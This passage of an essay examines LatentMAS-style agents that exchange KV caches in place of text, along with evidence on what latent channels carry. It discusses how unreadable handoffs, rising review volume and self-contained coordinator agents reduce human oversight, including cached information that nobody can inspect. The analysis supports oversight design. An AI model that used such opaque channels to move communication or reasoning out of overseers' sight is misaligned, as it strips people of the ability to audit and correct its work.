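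Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS in which agents exchange internal states instead of text. As a language model reads, each of its layers stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The model later compares new material with the keys to decide which values to use. This store is called the KV cache, and it works as the model's short-term memory. LatentMAS uses it as follows:

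1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions. A model would normally turn its final internal vector, h, into a token and read that token back in. Here it skips the token and feeds the vector back directly.
2. Output vectors look different from the input vectors that the model expects, so a fixed matrix converts them: e = hW, where W ≈ W_out⁺W_in. W_in turns tokens into input vectors, W_out turns output vectors into scores for each possible token, and W_out⁺ approximately reverses W_out. This requires no training.
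3. After up to 80 such steps, the system copies the agent's whole KV cache, which covers both what it read and what it worked out.
4. The system puts this copy in front of the next agent's own cache, layer by layer. The next agent can then use the first agent's memory as if it had done the reading itself.
5. Only the last agent writes any text.

The table shows the results for the model Qwen3-8B on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, with four agents working in sequence.

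| | Single agent | Text-based team | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Output tokens | 12,891 | 38,596 | 8,953 |
| Seconds per run | 421 | 2,808 | 688 |

LatentMAS solved only one more problem than the text-based team, but was much faster. It took 267 seconds longer than the single agent, while the text-based team took 2,387 seconds longer. On average across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate than text-based teams that worked in sequence, used 70.8% fewer output tokens and ran 4 times as fast. Compared with text-based teams of specialists with a summariser, it was also on average 4.6% more accurate, used 83.7% fewer output tokens and ran 4.3 times as fast.

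Some of these savings come from the agents no longer reasoning in text, a change an integrated agent could also make, rather than from more efficient handoffs. Zou and colleagues tested a version in which agents reasoned in text but still handed over their caches. It scored 90.1% on school mathematics, 68.0% on coding and 71.2% on medical questions, while the ordinary text-based team scored 92.3%, 69.5% and 75.0%. The unreadable handoff therefore did not improve accuracy by itself.

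### What do the internal states carry?

In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 methods, Liu (2026) estimates that one token conveys at most about 17 bits, while a single internal vector could in principle carry over 40,000. But the receiving agent might not use what the vector contains.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the receiving agent the cache from a different question. On standard mathematics, science and medical questions, Qwen3 models scored within 2.8 points of what they scored with the right cache. In one medical test, a blank cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The agent seems to have needed a well-formed cache, regardless of which question it came from.

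But when the sender had facts that the receiver lacked, the right cache gave Qwen3-8B a perfect score, while an irrelevant one gave 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing among the four options. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found both effects on harder mathematics problems. Receiving a message raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points, and a message from another problem still raised it by 8.3 points.

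Research is more like the test with private facts, because one service often has details that another lacks. In the document-ordering experiment, the search service left an appendix out of its summary. If the hypothesis service had received the search service's cache from reading the documents, it would still have had access to the appendix when it became relevant.

It is unclear whether internal states do this better than text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained models to convert each other's caches. When the receiver couldn't see the source material, the converted caches beat text in at least 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which internal states matched text but never beat it. Most of these experiments use small models, so they don't settle Ngo's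 claim about the most advanced systems. They suggest, though, that readable handoffs can add a lot of time, which gives developers a reason to abandon them.

### What happens to the boundaries?

Passing a full cache between services removes the limits on what each one knows. The hypothesis service would receive everything the search service had read, and nobody could inspect the cache to see what it contained. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such internal states may hold sensitive information even though people can't read them. Independent checks may also be weaker, because a reviewer that starts from the author's internal state is more likely to follow the author's reasoning.

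Passing internal states is also easiest between copies of the same model, which are the least diverse checkers. Deng and colleagues gave a small model a passage with the answer blanked out, along with the cache of another copy that had read the full passage. After some training, it answered 69.5% of the questions, about as many as when it read the full passage. When the cache came from a model of another family, it answered at most 8%, no better than with a cache that lacked the answer. *See What I See, Know What I Think* had more success across families, but its method needs training. Text works between any two language models, so a lab can replace one component without rebuilding its connections to the others.

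Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text answer from the same context. The text doesn't go to the next agent, but people can read it to look for mistakes. In 100 selected cases from school mathematics, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the agents' final answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong.

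This makes the text a useful warning sign, but not a translation of the message. The same model may well fail on the same hard problems whether it reasons in text or in vectors, so the two results would often agree even if the text revealed nothing about the message. Writing the text also uses some of the tokens that LatentMAS saves.

Liu recommends that agents exchange internal states instead of text when they are closely connected, have compatible models and need speed, and when users don't need to see the messages between them. The lab's services might meet the first three conditions. But the lab had to look back through those messages when the reviewer asked whether both groups had trained on the same amount of text. Liu points out that text messages also serve as an audit log, which is easy to undervalue until something goes wrong.

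### Readable interfaces that also save work

The text-based teams in Zou's comparison passed on their written reasoning, which took tens of thousands of tokens on hard problems. But readable handoffs can be much shorter. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, a message of about 130 tokens prevented nearly all the failures caused by a changed function.

Typed interfaces can take even less work to check. They specify what kind of value belongs in each field, and ordinary software checks it. If the lab's proposal had required a table giving the maximum length of a "short" document of each type, the coding service's single limit of 500 words would have failed the check immediately, and a person could have seen why. Tests similarly let one agent rely on another's code without reading all of it.

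Machine-checked proofs can save even more reading. A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step, so the receiving service doesn't have to trust the sender or repeat the work. A person can read the statement being proved and leave the proof to the checker. But the statement still has to be the right one. The coding service could prove that its program selects every document under 500 words, but this wouldn't show that "short" meant under 500 words.

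Clear structure also helps AI systems. Teams with more modular code scored higher on one of the programs that Lyu and colleagues studied. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company. Some said that AI tools miss important context more often in old code that mixes several styles, and copy bad patterns they find there. In a larger survey, developers rated improvements to the conditions for review, such as writing down unstated knowledge for AI tools, among the most helpful strategies. A lab may therefore have a selfish reason to keep its interfaces tidy and documented.

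That reason may weaken as models improve. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a pilot study in one company's codebase, gave a coding agent explicit descriptions of what roles parts of the code play. It suggests that stronger agents may infer these roles themselves when the code is regular, but that explicit boundaries may remain useful in large, inconsistent systems.

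### Ten times as many handoffs

Even if every message stays readable, someone has to read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project grows from 50 handoffs to 500 because better AI has made each one easier and ten times as reliable. Its reviewers still have time to read 25, which they choose at random.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | 50 | 500 |
| Machine cost per handoff | $10 | $0.50 |
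| Total machine cost | $500 | $250 |
| Share that people read | 50% | 5% |
| Expected number of faulty handoffs | 1 | 1 |
| Expected number of faulty handoffs that nobody reads | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Coordination between machines now takes half as much effort, but errors are nearly twice as likely to go unread. If reading a handoff takes ten minutes, reading half of them used to take about four hours and would now take about 42. Coordination can therefore become easier for the AI services while the time people need to follow their work rises tenfold.

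Something like this is already happening to people who review code. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at the same company. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Oversized changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. And 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often.

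Reviewers used to be able to read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but now they often can't tell how much attention that colleague gave to what an AI wrote. Nearly half said that authors were more often unable to explain a change, about twice as many as said this happened less often. However, descriptions of changes more often included the necessary context than before.

These opinions come from a survey at one company, with a 9% response rate. But other evidence also points to extra work for reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes studies in which many AI-written changes received no human review, and in which people often guided the agents instead of inspecting the code.

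AI can help with reading too. Most of the surveyed developers thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than the others. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads led people to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI made keeping up harder, but it clearly hadn't solved the problem of volume.

A tool that directs people to the handoffs most likely to be faulty could help more. Suppose it flags 50 of the 500 handoffs, and the faulty one is among them 80% of the time. Reviewers who read 25 of the flagged handoffs have a 40% chance of seeing the fault, compared with 5% if they choose 25 of the 500 at random. They then depend on the tool, which people can test separately on old projects with known faults.

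Once somebody knows something is wrong, finding the source takes much less reading. If the handoffs form a chain and the fault remains visible after it enters, a person can check the middle message, rule out half the chain and repeat. This takes at most six checks for 50 handoffs and nine for 500. Real projects branch, and a fault may be hard to recognise, so the search will often take longer. Still, a readable record makes the search possible even for a project that nobody had time to follow.

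### Reading an agent's messages

Suppose the lab's coordinator is an agent in most important respects. It keeps a plan, changes how the work is divided and controls the budget, but it sends its requests in plain English or a documented format, and the lab keeps a copy of each one.

People can then see what the coordinator is trying to do, even if they can't see how it decided. When the coordinator tells the coding service to make the accidental switch deliberate, the message shows that the project has a new aim. If the lab requires approval for such changes, somebody can object before the lab spends the remaining budget on new runs. People can also send the same request to a different model and compare the results, or change one fact in a message and see whether the answer changes as it should. They can still test the coding and analysis services separately, and the lab can still limit what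 each receives.

The messages show less about the coordinator's reasons. A request to repeat the short-first runs looks the same whether the coordinator doubts the result or only wants a more precise estimate. A lab can require a written reason with each important request and check whether later choices fit it, though that gives people more to read.

The messages also don't cover work that the coordinator does itself. If it reads the raw data, writes the code and interprets the curves to save handoffs, fewer intermediate results will appear in messages. In the extreme case, the lab sends one request and gets back one finished paper. Both would be in clear English, but the reviewer who asked about the amount of training text would have no handoffs to check.
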